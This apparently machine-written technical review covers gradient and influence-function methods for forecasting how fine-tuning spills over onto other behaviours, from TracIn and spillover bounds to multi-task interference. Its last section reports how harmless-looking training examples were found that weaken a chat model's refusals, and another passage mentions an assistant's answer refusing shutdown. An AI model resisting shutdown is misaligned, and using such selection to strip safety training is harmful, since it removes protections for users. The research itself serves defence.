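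Many researchers use the cosine anyway. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) explains that a few unusual training examples have very large gradients, and a dot product overestimates their influence. Nautiyal (2026) shows in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* how misleading gradient size can be. Nautiyal used reinforcement learning to plant a behaviour in a small Qwen model, then tried to find the training steps that had taught it. Ranking the steps by gradient size alone, ignoring the behaviour, found them at 4.2 to 4.5 times the chance rate. In two of three runs, this did at least as well as the best gradient method that took the behaviour into account. But the cosine can also distort scores. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, suspect that dividing by gradient length inflated the scores of very short texts, such as "Buenos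 Aires, October 23."

Side effects also depend on the optimiser, so a forecast is more reliable if it uses the step the optimiser will actually take. Adam, a common optimiser, rescales each weight's step, and its first step moves every weight by about the same amount. For a behaviour with gradient (−3, 2.5), the dot product with A is +1, so a plain step lowers the loss by 0.01, but Adam's first step would raise it by 0.005.

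The second term in the expansion contains H_B, the Hessian of B's loss. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives, which shows how much each slope changes as each weight moves. If the curvature along the step is h, the term equals ½ · 0.0001 · 25 · h, or 0.00125h. This is about 1% of the change predicted for B when h = 1, and enough to cancel that change when h = 88. The term grows with the square of the step size, while the predicted change grows only in proportion to it, so at η = 0.1 a curvature of 8.8 is enough to cancel the predicted change.

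Curvature matters most when the dot product is close to zero. A behaviour with gradient (4, −3) has a dot product of 0 with A, but its loss still changes by 0.00125h. So a forecast of no side effect is less reliable than a forecast of a large side effect.

The first-order estimate can be very accurate for a single step. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, trained a small network of 240,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits. At each step they compared the predicted and actual changes in loss on 100 test images, and found a correlation of 0.978. One can also take the step and measure B's loss, which is the idea behind task affinity in multi-task training.

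### Adding up the steps

Fine-tuning takes many steps, and both gradients change along the way. TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, credits each training example with the loss changes at the steps that used it. Recomputing gradients at every step would mean replaying the whole run, so the practical version uses checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training:

influence of example a on example b = Σᵢ ηᵢ · (gradient of a at checkpoint i) · (gradient of b at checkpoint i).

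Suppose the dot products at three checkpoints are 11, 4 and −2, with η = 0.01 throughout. The estimated fall in loss is 0.11 + 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.13. A forecaster has only the starting model and would have to assume that the dot product stays at 11, which gives an estimate of 0.33. How often this assumption fails over long runs is an empirical question.

The formula also works for examples that were never in the training data. Garima's team interpret the result as the influence an example would have had if the model had trained on it at those checkpoints. Forecasting side effects means applying the formula this way, with the untuned model as the only checkpoint.

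"Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" tested TracIn on an image classifier after giving 10% of its training images wrong labels. A mislabelled image should have a large influence on its own loss, because few other images support its label. Sorting by this self-influence placed more than 80% of the mislabelled images in the first fifth of the list, while two older methods found fewer than half. However, an early checkpoint ranked more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, and a later one ranked more mislabelled trucks there, so any single checkpoint gives incomplete information about the errors.

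### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how the final weights would differ if the training set had contained one more example. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, set out the derivation. Suppose training has reached a minimum, where the slopes from all the examples cancel out. Adding example A with a small weight ε upsets the balance, and the weights move until the other examples' slopes cancel the new one. To first order they move by −ε H⁻¹ g_A, so

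change in B's loss ≈ −ε · g_Bᵀ H⁻¹ g_A.

Here H is the Hessian of the loss on the whole training set. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a pull on the weights into the resulting movement. The weights move less in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the same movement would raise the loss on the other training examples more.

This correction can reverse a forecast. Suppose the curvature is 1 for the first weight and 4 for the second. Then H⁻¹ g_A is (3, 1) instead of (3, 4), and its dot product with C's gradient is 6 − 3 = 3, whereas the plain dot product was −6. The influence function therefore predicts that C's loss will fall rather than rise.

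The assumptions behind this formula don't hold for language models. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and H may have no inverse. Researchers usually replace H with G + λI, where G is an approximation of H that never has negative curvature and λ is a small "damping" constant. The formula then estimates instead how the weights would respond to the extra example if training also penalised changes to the predictions on other data and movement away from the current weights. Grosse and colleagues expect this version to miss large reorganisations of a model during training.

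In narrow fine-tuning, the developer usually trains on the new data alone, so nothing penalises changes to the model's predictions on other inputs. The inverse Hessian may then account for a penalty that is absent, and the plain dot product of the gradients could better approximate the effect of the first training steps.

The correction does seem to help trace what a model has already learned. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences containing a particular construction or fact, so they could check which sentences had taught it. They looked at the ten training sentences with the highest scores for each test item. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of these sentences contained the construction, compared with 30% for reflexives such as "himself" and at most 35% for facts. Plain gradient similarity was the weakest of three gradient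 methods, and one with a detailed curvature correction was the most consistent. Many of the apparent misses were still relevant, since a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

### Making the calculation affordable

In a model with 8 billion weights, one gradient takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Storing the gradients of 6,000 training examples would take 96 terabytes, and the Hessian would have 64 billion billion entries.

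K-FAC, the curvature method that was most consistent in Sindlinger's tests, treats each layer separately. It approximates a layer's Hessian using two smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the full Hessian has about 280 trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have about 17 million each. Grosse's team used a refined version, EK-FAC, on models with up to 52 billion weights.

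The gradients also need compressing. Random projection multiplies each gradient by a random matrix R with far fewer rows than columns, and (R g_A) · (R g_B) stays close to g_A · g_B. This guarantee does not automatically extend to scores that use H⁻¹ (*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, 2026). The inverse magnifies directions with little curvature, so small projection errors in those directions can become large.

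Low-rank methods use the structure of the gradients. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes several, including LoGra and LoRIF. LoGra projects each layer's gradient with two small matrices. LoRIF stores the projected gradients as products of thin matrices and keeps only the main directions of curvature. If the developer fine-tunes with LoRA, the gradient covers only the added weights, so it is much smaller even before projection.

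These savings reduce accuracy. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times to measure the real effect of changing the training data. They then correlated each method's predictions with the results:

| Method | Where it takes its gradients | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step, computed exactly | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.387 |
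| EK-FAC | One checkpoint | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | One checkpoint, compressed | 0.184 |

MAGIC's result supports the basic theory, because gradients followed through the whole training run almost completely determine the outcome. But MAGIC works only after the run has happened, so it can't make forecasts. The methods that use only one checkpoint, as a forecast must, did far worse. This test was probably harder than most safety applications, since it compared passages of ordinary Wikipedia text with one another. Telling the effects of insecure code from those of secure code may be easier.

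### A geometric account of spillover

The dot product covers only one training step and one pair of behaviours. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues analyse a complete fine-tuning run. They prove that under certain conditions a model cannot learn a few new examples without also changing its outputs on other inputs.

Their argument uses the gradient of the model's output instead of the gradient of its loss. For the simple model f(x) = w · x, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is x. Suppose a developer wants to raise the output for x = (3, 4) by 5. Gradient descent moves the weights along (3, 4) until they have changed by (0.6, 0.8), which raises the output by 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. The same change raises the output for (1, 2) by 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, although the model never trained on that input. The output for (4, −3) changes by 2.4 − 2.4 = 0.

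Fine-tuning on several examples can move the weights along any combination of the examples' gradients. The set of these combinations is the fine-tuning tangent space. The theory defines spillover as half the average squared change in the model's outputs on a chosen set of other inputs. It defines the tangent-space overlap, γ, as the smallest root-mean-square change in those outputs that can result from moving the weights one unit in the tangent space.

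The main result is a lower bound:

spillover ≥ c · (γ · r / σ)²,

where r is the total gap between the model's original outputs and the new targets, σ is the fastest rate at which the outputs on the fine-tuning examples can respond to a weight change, and c is a constant. (The full theorem also allows for rescaling the outputs.) The reasoning is short. To close a gap of r, the weights must move by at least about r/σ. Nearly all of this movement stays within the tangent space, where each unit of movement changes the other outputs by at least γ.

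The proof assumes squared-error loss, plain gradient descent that fits the examples completely, and far fewer training targets than weights. The examples must also pull the weights in independent directions. The model must stay in the "lazy" regime, in which the weights move so little that the output gradients barely change, and this keeps the non-linear part of the model's response small.

Keeping weight changes small, for example with a penalty on movement, is a common precaution against side effects, but according to the theorem it isn't enough, because the weights still have to move far enough for the model to learn the new examples. In Awasthi and colleagues' test on a small attention network, a penalty considerably reduced total weight movement, but spillover remained large when the overlap was large.

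In their main experiment, they drew the fine-tuning inputs and the evaluation inputs from two six-dimensional spaces and varied how many directions the spaces shared. With 32 fine-tuning examples, average spillover in the attention network rose from 0.006 with no shared directions to 0.149 with all six shared. In another test, evaluation inputs further from the fine-tuning data had more spillover, which they present as evidence that closeness in input space is not the cause. That test is less convincing because the distant inputs were also larger, and in a linear model larger inputs make the output respond more to any weight change.

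Under this account, fine-tuning has no side effects when the weight update lies entirely in directions that do not affect the other outputs, as with the input (4, −3). An overlap of zero does not guarantee this, because it means only that at least one harmless direction exists, and training may use other directions. In the experiments, however, spillover stayed close to zero for every size of fine-tuning set when the two spaces shared no directions. The team suggest that developers control the direction of an update as well as its size, or move away from lazy fine-tuning on a few examples.

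The theorem does not apply directly to the insecure-code experiment. A language model has one output for every vocabulary entry at every token, so 6,000 answers of 100 tokens each, with a vocabulary of 150,000, give 90 billion outputs. Even in a model with 32 billion weights, the gradients of these outputs could not all be linearly independent. The bound also weakens as the dataset grows, because a larger tangent space is more likely to contain a harmless direction. Finally, spillover is a squared quantity, so the theorem can't be used to tell whether a side effect is good or bad. The sign of a dot product at least shows whether a loss will rise or fall.

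### Is loss a good stand-in for behaviour?

The gradient for "malicious advice" describes how to make the exact words of some sample answers more likely, but a model can become malicious without using those words. The model can also assign a higher probability to a malicious answer and still never give it.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, then checked whether the training example with the highest gradient score for a harmful answer was harmful. With the plain dot product as the score, the top example was harmful in 95% of cases when half the data was harmful, 29% when a quarter was, and 0.1% when 8% was. They conclude that changes in a model's weights do not necessarily reflect changes in its behaviour.

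The last figure is far below the 8% expected from random choice, which suggests a systematic distortion and not just a weak signal. Large gradients from some harmless examples are a plausible cause, given Nautiyal's findings. Li and colleagues also tested whether a method can identify harmful examples after a model has learned them, which is a different task from forecasting their effects.

Surface wording is a problem, but it may become less serious in larger models. Grosse's team looked for the pretraining texts that most influenced an AI assistant's refusal to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the top texts merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer. For a model with 52 billion weights, they included a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's crew prepares to leave the computer Hal behind. Even so, influence fell almost to zero when the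 researchers reversed the order of key phrases.

A better target can also help. The simplest improvement is to average the gradients of many sample answers, which reduces the influence of each answer's peculiarities. Another is to compare a harmful answer with a harmless answer to the same prompt. If training lowers the loss by 0.11 on the harmful answer but by 0.15 on the harmless one, the harmful answer has become less likely relative to the harmless one, even though its own dot product was positive. In Sindlinger's experiments, subtracting the score for an incorrect sentence was essential for two of the four grammatical constructions, but made little difference for the other two and for facts.

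Quirke and colleagues describe a way to compute a gradient for the behaviour itself. The model generates several answers to a prompt, and a second language model scores how strongly each one shows the behaviour. Suppose the scores are 90, 10, 10 and 10. Subtracting their average of 30 gives weights of 60, −20, −20 and −20. Combining the answers' gradients using these weights gives a direction that raises the expected score. The method works only if the scores differ. If an untuned model never gives a misaligned answer, as happened with GPT-4o on Betley's questions, every score is the same and the gradient is zero. A forecaster would first have to elicit some misaligned answers, perhaps with a system prompt.

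Results from Paulo and colleagues suggest that influence scores can capture more than what is visible in the text. They rated each piece of bad advice for qualities such as wrongness and assertiveness. The ratings correlated somewhat with the influence scores, but filtering the data by rating worked less well than filtering by influence. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a forecast made on one model may not hold for another.

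Kowal and colleagues propose Concept Influence, which replaces the gradient of B's loss with the gradient of the activation along a trait direction, so that the target is no longer a sample's wording. They compared it with the ordinary influence function on a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The ordinary influence function highlighted training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence highlighted conspiracy theories and criminality. Concept Influence also performed better when they filtered the training data and retrained, and it used about the same amount of compute. But, like the projection difference, it works only for traits that someone has already named.

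## Evidence from training models on several tasks at once

Multi-task learning trains one network on several tasks together. The tasks usually share most of the weights, but each has its own small output part, called a head. *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (Standley, Zamir and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to find pedestrians, judge distances and predict movements within tens of milliseconds, which is easier with one network than with three. But training on one task often worsens performance on another. Researchers call this task interference or negative transfer. They have used gradients to detect and prevent it since at least 2018, the longest practical test that gradient measures have had.

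Results from joint training don't apply directly to narrow fine-tuning. In joint training the network keeps training on both tasks, so later steps can repair damage one task does to the other, whereas narrow fine-tuning trains only one behaviour. Most of the older experiments also trained small image networks from scratch. A language model has already learned its other behaviours when fine-tuning begins, and it doesn't have a separate output head for each one.

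### Switching a second task on and off

*Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) proposes a rule for training on a main task alongside an auxiliary task that is included only because it might help the main one. Each training step computes both tasks' gradients on the shared weights and adds them together if their cosine similarity is zero or positive. Otherwise, the step uses only the main task's gradient.

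Du and colleagues use a one-weight example to show that the cosine can change as the weight changes, even when the tasks stay the same, which is why the rule repeats this check at every step. The main loss is (θ − 10)² and the auxiliary loss is θ². At θ = −20, both losses fall as θ rises, so the cosine is 1. At θ = 5, the main loss falls as θ rises but the auxiliary loss grows, so the cosine is −1. They proved that with small enough steps the rule still reaches a minimum of the main loss, though it may take longer than training on the main task alone.

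They tested the rule on six pairs of image classes, with one yes-or-no recognition task per class. Three pairs were close, such as Siberian husky and malamute, and three were distant, such as Komodo dragon and traffic light. The gradient cosine was higher for the close pairs and mostly negative for the distant ones. Adding a distant task without the rule lowered accuracy on the main task throughout training. With the rule, accuracy recovered, but only after about 15,000 steps.

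Gradient cosine tracked real interference here, on six pairs from the two extremes of similarity. An activation measure might have done equally well, because Du and colleagues chose the pairs partly by a distance between image embeddings, which are activations from an already trained network.

Noise was a problem in other tests. In 1,000 small navigation games, the auxiliary signal came from a teacher that had learned a version of the game with extra rewards. The rule averaged about 3 points, while training without the teacher and always following the teacher each averaged about 1. But when the teacher was perfect, the rule did worse than always following it, because noisy gradients sometimes made good advice appear to conflict with the main task.

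Du and colleagues also warn that the cosine similarity between gradients reflects only the immediate effect of a training step. A step that raises the main task's loss now may build features that lower it later.

### Conflicting gradients and gradient surgery

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls two gradients conflicting when their cosine is negative. The gradients of behaviours A and C in the earlier two-weight example, (3, 4) and (2, −3), conflict because their dot product is −6. Training on both behaviours together still lowers both losses. The sum of the gradients is (5, 1), and its dot products with the gradients of A and C are 19 and 7, so a joint step with η = 0.01 lowers A's loss by about 0.19 and C's by about 0.07.

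According to Yu and colleagues, conflict does harm when two other conditions hold as well:

- **One gradient is much longer than the other.** If A's gradient were (30, 40), the sum would be (32, 37), and the same step would raise C's loss by about 0.47.
- **The joint loss curves steeply upwards along the step.** The first-order estimate then exaggerates the improvement in A and understates the damage to C.

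Their remedy, gradient surgery or PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them. When the dot product is negative, A's gradient becomes

new g_A = g_A − (g_A · g_C / |g_C|²) · g_C,

and C's changes in the same way. In the example, A's gradient becomes (3.92, 2.62), which is at right angles to C's original gradient, and C's becomes (2.72, −2.04). Their sum is (6.64, 0.58), so the predicted falls in loss are now 0.22 for A and 0.12 for C. With more than two tasks, the method works through the others in random order.

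For two tasks, the formula equals a weighted sum of the original gradients, here 1.24 · g_A + 1.46 · g_C. Surgery therefore lengthens the step and gives extra weight to the task with the shorter gradient. A developer could get both effects without surgery by raising the learning rate and changing the task weights.

In the original experiments, one network trained with surgery reached 71% accuracy on an image set divided into 20 tasks, compared with 67.7% for separate networks. Adding surgery to a more elaborate network raised its accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. On 10 manipulation tasks for a simulated robot, ordinary joint training failed on half, while joint training with surgery succeeded on all 10. Training separately on each task also succeeded on all 10, but needed about 2 million more samples.

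Yu and colleagues then followed two of the robot tasks through the first 100 iterations. Curvature stayed high. Until the robot began to learn the second task, gradients that conflicted usually also differed greatly in length. This fits their account, but two tasks are weak evidence that the three conditions explain interference in general.

### Does removing the conflict help?

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that gradient surgery has no clear objective at each step and that its success depends on the random ordering of the tasks. This suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right.

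Two larger re-examinations followed in 2022. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared gradient surgery and similar methods with simply adding the losses. No method consistently did better than addition when addition was combined with the standard protections against overfitting and unstable training. On a two-digit recognition test, for example, the confidence intervals of all the methods overlapped over ten runs. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods had looked better because they reduce overfitting, which techniques that need less computation can also do.

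An earlier result from Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, supports this explanation. When they kept the weights from the point in training where each network did best on held-out data, one of the specialised methods sometimes did worse than plain joint training. When they trained every network for a fixed 100 epochs, all the networks did worse than before, but every specialised method clearly beat plain joint training.

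In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) studied translation from English into French and Chinese, which they chose because they expected a lot of interference between the two languages. They first trained ordinary models with fixed task weights, giving French from 10% to 90% of the examples. The results traced a trade-off curve, along which one language improves only if the other gets worse. Gradient surgery and the competing methods all gave results on this curve. In most runs, the task weights these methods produced barely changed during training, so the methods were in effect using a fixed weighting. Computing separate gradients also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5, and using the same compute to train a larger model improved both languages.

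With Romanian, which had 610,000 training examples compared with French's 41 million, a fixed weighting beat all the specialised methods on test data. Xin and colleagues also found that a coarse search for the learning rate made results vary six to seven times as much as repeating a run with new random seeds. Some of the earlier gains may have come from badly tuned baselines.

These results don't refute the dot product as a forecast of what the next step will do. Kurin's and Xin's teams tested whether editing the update leads to a better final model, not whether a loss tends to rise after a negative dot product. The weighted sum above shows why editing the update can fail to improve the final model even if the dot product forecasts the next step well.

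Their results weaken the case for long-range forecasts. Removing the conflict between tasks at every training step did not give Xin's translation models better results than ordinary training could reach, as it should have if conflict at individual steps determined how the two tasks end up. The outcome depended largely on the balance of the training data, and narrow fine-tuning is the extreme case, where all the data is for one behaviour. However, the translation models had only 120 to 187 million parameters and learned both languages from scratch. A large pretrained model may have more room to learn one behaviour without losing another.

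### Task affinity

Fifty and colleagues used gradients to decide which tasks should share a network in the first place. Their measure, task affinity, works as follows:

1. Train one network on all the tasks together.
2. At a given step, take a trial step on the shared weights using only task i's gradient.
3. Measure task j's loss on the same batch before and after the trial step, and compute

affinity of i onto j = 1 − (j's loss after) / (j's loss before).

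4. Undo the trial step, repeat it for the other tasks, and continue the joint training.
5. Average each affinity over the whole run.

If a step on i lowers j's loss from 2.00 to 1.98, the affinity is 0.01. A negative value means training on i makes j worse. For a small step, the affinity is roughly η · (g_i · g_j) / (j's loss), so it is closely related to the dot product. Because it is measured by actually taking the step, the affinity also includes the effect of curvature, which the dot product leaves out.

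To score a larger group, the method averages the pairwise affinities. If tasks a, b and c share a network, the score for a is the average of b's affinity onto a and c's affinity onto a. A search then finds the set of networks with the highest total score, within a limit on the number of networks. The result is a forecast, since nobody has trained those networks yet, but it requires one full run of joint training.

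The benchmark for such forecasts is the work of Standley et al., who measured groupings directly. They took five image tasks, including depth estimation and edge detection, and trained a separate network for each of the 31 possible combinations. They also tried an approximation that needs less compute. It trains networks only on single tasks and pairs, then averages the pairs' results to predict how larger groups will perform. This method nearly always found groupings close to the best.

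On the same five tasks, Fifty's affinity groupings had a test loss 10.0% lower than a single network trained on all five, and 1.5% lower than five separate networks. They were 2.5% better than the groupings from Standley's approximation when the limit was two networks, but worse when it was three. On nine face-recognition tasks from the CelebA dataset, the affinity groupings were better than the approximation's and took 1/22 of the time to find. They were also better than groupings by gradient cosine on CelebA, but the two methods were equal on the five image tasks.

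Picking the single best partner for a task is harder. For each of the nine CelebA tasks, Fifty and colleagues compared the partner with the highest affinity to the partner that helped most. The highest-affinity partner was better than a random choice for seven tasks, including two where it was the best partner, and was the worst partner for one. On average, it gained 1.8% over a random partner, compared with 2.9% for the best partner. Fifty and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 between the gains from the highest-affinity partners and the best possible gains, but this falls to about 0.63 without one task that had a gain of 8.4%.

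The quality of the groupings also depends on when affinity is measured. At the start of training, all the CelebA tasks had similar positive affinities, and differences appeared only later. Groupings based on the whole run were 5.1% better than random ones, compared with 3.7% for groupings based on the first quarter. A forecaster who has only the starting weights might do worse, although this may not apply to a pretrained language model, which is not at the same stage as a new image network.

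Which tasks train well together also depends on the model and its settings. Fifty's team identified the best task groupings at double the original learning rate. When used at the original rate, these groupings performed 1.2% to 3.2% worse than the best ones for that rate. Network size matters much more. Standley and colleagues found that learning semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel by the kind of object it shows) alongside edge detection made edge detection 35% worse in a network with 4 million weights and 28% better in one with 16.5 million. Across all task pairs, the effects in the two networks had a correlation of only 0.08. Side effects measured in a small model may therefore be a poor guide to those in a large one.

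Similar tasks didn't reliably help each other either. Depth estimation and surface normals (the direction that each surface faces) both concern three-dimensional shape, but training them together in the smaller network made them slightly worse on average. The most helpful pair was surface normals and edge detection. Training on surface normals improved the other task in 15 of 16 pairings, but performance on surface normals usually got worse. Some of what looks like a relationship between two tasks is therefore a general property of one of them.

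Later work has also tried to predict the gains with a trained model instead of deriving them from gradients. *Task Grouping for Automated Multi-Task Machine Learning via Task Affinity Prediction* (2023) defines affinity as the reduction in error from joint training compared with separate training. It trains a predictor of affinity and uses it to search for good groups of tasks.

### Comparisons with representation-based measures

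The main tests of representation similarity come from transfer learning, in which a network trains first on one task and then on another. These studies measure whether training on the first task improves performance on the second after the network has trained on both. A side effect is a change in performance on the second task after training on the first alone, so this evidence is also indirect.

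In *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning*, Dwivedi and Roig (2019) used a method from neuroscience to compare networks trained on different tasks. They showed the same 500 images to two networks and computed, for each network, how different its activations were for every pair of images (124,750 pairs). They then took the Spearman correlation between the two sets of differences. A high correlation means that images with similar activations in one network tend to have similar activations in the other, even if the two networks' activations differ in length or format.

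For 17 image tasks, these similarities had an average correlation of 0.70 with how well the tasks transferred to one another. The most similar network was the best starting point for 7 of the tasks and among the best five for 16. A random choice would be among the best five for about 5 tasks. Small networks trained on a fraction of the data gave similar rankings, so comparing a new task with the others requires training only a small model on it.

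A method that predicts transfer may not predict interference. Standley and colleagues compared their joint-training results with published transfer results for the same tasks and found a slightly negative correlation in all four of their experiments (−0.12 to −0.24). Each comparison had only ten pairs of tasks, so a moderate positive correlation could have gone undetected, but there is no sign of a strong one.

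The method also needs a trained network for each task, which was normal in 2019. A forecaster today can instead record one language model's activations on both kinds of text before any fine-tuning, but Dwivedi and Roig's results don't show how well this would work.

Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, made a more direct comparison between activations and gradients. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 110 million weights, on one of 33 language tasks and then on another, covering more than 3,000 combinations of tasks and amounts of data. They summarised each task in two ways:

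- **The text-based embedding** is BERT's average final-layer activation over the task's texts. It uses the original model and ignores the correct answers.
- **The gradient-based embedding** comes from a copy of BERT after fine-tuning on the task. It mainly records the average squared gradient for each weight, which indicates how sensitive the task's loss is to that weight.

For each target task, they ranked the 32 possible first tasks by the cosine between embeddings, then checked the rank of the task that was actually best. Lower numbers in the table are better, and guessing would average 16.5.

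| Target tasks | Examples per task | Text-based | Gradient-based | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | All | 13.1 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Classification | 1,000 | 13.2 | 11.6 | 11.4 |
| Question answering | All | 6.8 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Question answering | 1,000 | 7.6 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Labelling words | All | 10.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Labelling words | 1,000 | 10.1 | 5.5 | 5.3 |

Gradients did better in every row, by a wide margin in two and narrowly in the rest. However, the comparison favours them, because the gradient-based embedding used the correct answers and a model already trained on the task, while the text-based embedding used neither. The text-based embedding mostly captured where the texts came from, so two tasks that both used Wikipedia looked alike even if they required quite different things. In today's language models the answers are also text, so activations can cover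 them, and the projection difference relies on this.

The gradient-based embedding also differs from the usual gradient similarity because it squares the gradients, which removes their sign. For example, (2, −3) and (−2, 3) both become (4, 9). The embedding can show that two tasks depend on the same weights, but not whether they would move those weights in the same direction. This may be enough for choosing a helpful first task, but forecasting side effects requires the direction.

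Both embeddings also failed to predict some of the strangest effects. For example, with little training data, a reading test that involves arithmetic benefited most from prior training on labelling words, such as by part of speech.

### Side effects among language-model tasks

*Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (Krishna, Naik and colleagues, 2025) reports side effects in the sense used here, measured by training on one task and testing on others with no second stage of training. Nine copies of Llama 3.2 3B were fine-tuned with LoRA, each on up to 10,000 examples from a different dataset, and all were given the same ten tests. The table shows accuracy in per cent on five of them.

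| Fine-tuning data | Maths problems | Code | Paraphrases | Flipkart reviews | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 21.6 | 46.3 | 63.6 | 51.5 |
| Maths problems | 45.0 | 20.5 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 49.7 |
| Arithmetic | 13.4 | 21.7 | 44.6 | 57.9 | 53.0 |
| Code | 19.2 | 29.4 | 45.7 | 70.9 | 51.2 |
| Paraphrases | 8.6 | 20.8 | 70.1 | 12.1 | 46.8 |
| Logical inference | 9.3 | 20.6 | 57.7 | 5.9 | 53.5 |
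| Toxic text | 12.7 | 21.5 | 56.4 | 83.9 | 51.0 |
| Flipkart reviews | 14.6 | 21.8 | 55.6 | 92.7 | 77.2 |
| Amazon reviews | 13.0 | 22.5 | 55.5 | 40.0 | 69.1 |
| IMDB reviews | 12.8 | 22.2 | 55.4 | 85.6 | 91.5 |

Many of these effects differ from what the tasks' subjects would suggest. Training on code improved the maths score by 9.4 points, while training on arithmetic improved it by only 3.6. Training on maths, however, slightly lowered the code score. Training on Amazon reviews lowered the Flipkart review score by 24 points, even though both tasks involve judging whether a customer is pleased. Training on toxic text, a different task, raised it by 20.

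Krishna and colleagues trace several of these effects to statistical properties of the datasets. The arithmetic answers are short, while the code answers are closer in length to worked maths solutions, and fine-tuned models tend to carry their answer length over to new tasks. Label proportions also matter. When the team raised the share of negative Flipkart reviews from about 20% to 50%, without changing the task, the model's score on IMDB fell from 77.2% to 57.8%. A similarity measure that uses only the reviews might miss this change entirely, but one that also includes the answers, through either activations or gradients, could detect it.

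Some of the gains and losses may have little to do with ability. The logical-inference data and the Flipkart test both use "neutral" as a label, so the 5.9% score on Flipkart could come from a model that labels nearly every review neutral. On the paraphrase test, five quite different classification datasets all brought the score to between 55% and 58%. This looks more like drift towards a shared tendency, such as favouring the more common answer, than five separate improvements in recognising paraphrases.

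The tests also differ in how much their scores change. Training on other tasks never changed the code score by more than about one point, but it always changed the Flipkart score by at least five points, and by as much as 58. A forecaster could therefore roughly predict the size of many of these effects from the test alone, without comparing it with the training data. Anyone evaluating activation or gradient similarity on a table like this one should first check that the similarity measure predicts better than such a forecast.

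## Gradient evidence on emergent misalignment and lost safety training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken this training even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. If gradient similarity can forecast this side effect, the gradients of the responsible examples should resemble those of harmful answers before fine-tuning begins. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, tested this on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions and answers. They ranked the examples by gradient similarity and, separately, by activation similarity to a set of openly harmful examples, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model with extensive safety training, on a small number of top-ranked examples. Both rankings selected harmless-looking examples that weakened the model's refusals several times as much as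 a random selection did.

Hidden states did slightly better on Alpaca and gradients did clearly better on Dolly, so He and colleagues call the gradient ranking more consistent. But only the gradient ranking also used safe answers as a reference, which gave it an advantage. When both rankings used only the harmful examples, hidden states did better on both datasets. In that setup, the examples with gradients least like the harmful ones weakened safety at least as much as the most similar ones did, so similarity to harmful gradients does not measure risk by itself. This is probably because the gradient of a harmful answer also reflects things unrelated to harm, such as the answer's length, and comparing it with safe answers cancels some of them.

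### SimpleLoRIF and the filtering of Tulu 3

Computing a gradient for every example used to limit such rankings to fairly small datasets. Reddy and colleagues developed SimpleLoRIF, a reduced version of LoRIF, to rank about a million examples. It processes each example in three steps:

1. Compute gradients for only the last four transformer blocks of the model. A block is a group of layers, and the calculation runs backwards from the output, so it can stop after four.
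2. Compress the gradient of each weight matrix into a 32 by 32 table by random projection.
3. Approximate the table by the product of two lists of 32 numbers, u and v. This leaves 64 numbers to store instead of 1,024.

The similarity of examples a and b is

Σ (u_a · u_b)(v_a · v_b),

where the sum runs over the weight matrices. This equals the dot product of the two approximated gradients. SimpleLoRIF omits LoRIF's correction for curvature because the team needed only a ranking, not an estimate of how much each loss would change.

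They settled on four blocks after a test with mathematics problems, in which they used gradient similarity to predict which questions a model would start getting right after training. Four blocks gave an AUC of 0.684 and cut computing time by about 92%. Two blocks gave 0.65, and more than four added little. Gradient similarity was therefore only a moderate predictor, even for an intended effect of training.

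Reddy's team applied the method mainly to Tulu 3, an open collection of 939,343 examples for training chat models. Using the small model Qwen 3 0.6B, they compared each example with clusters drawn from 43,469 unsafe answers in the SafeRLHF dataset. They removed the 20% of examples most similar to those clusters and named the rest SafeTulu. Computing the gradients for Tulu 3 took about an hour on eight H100 processors.

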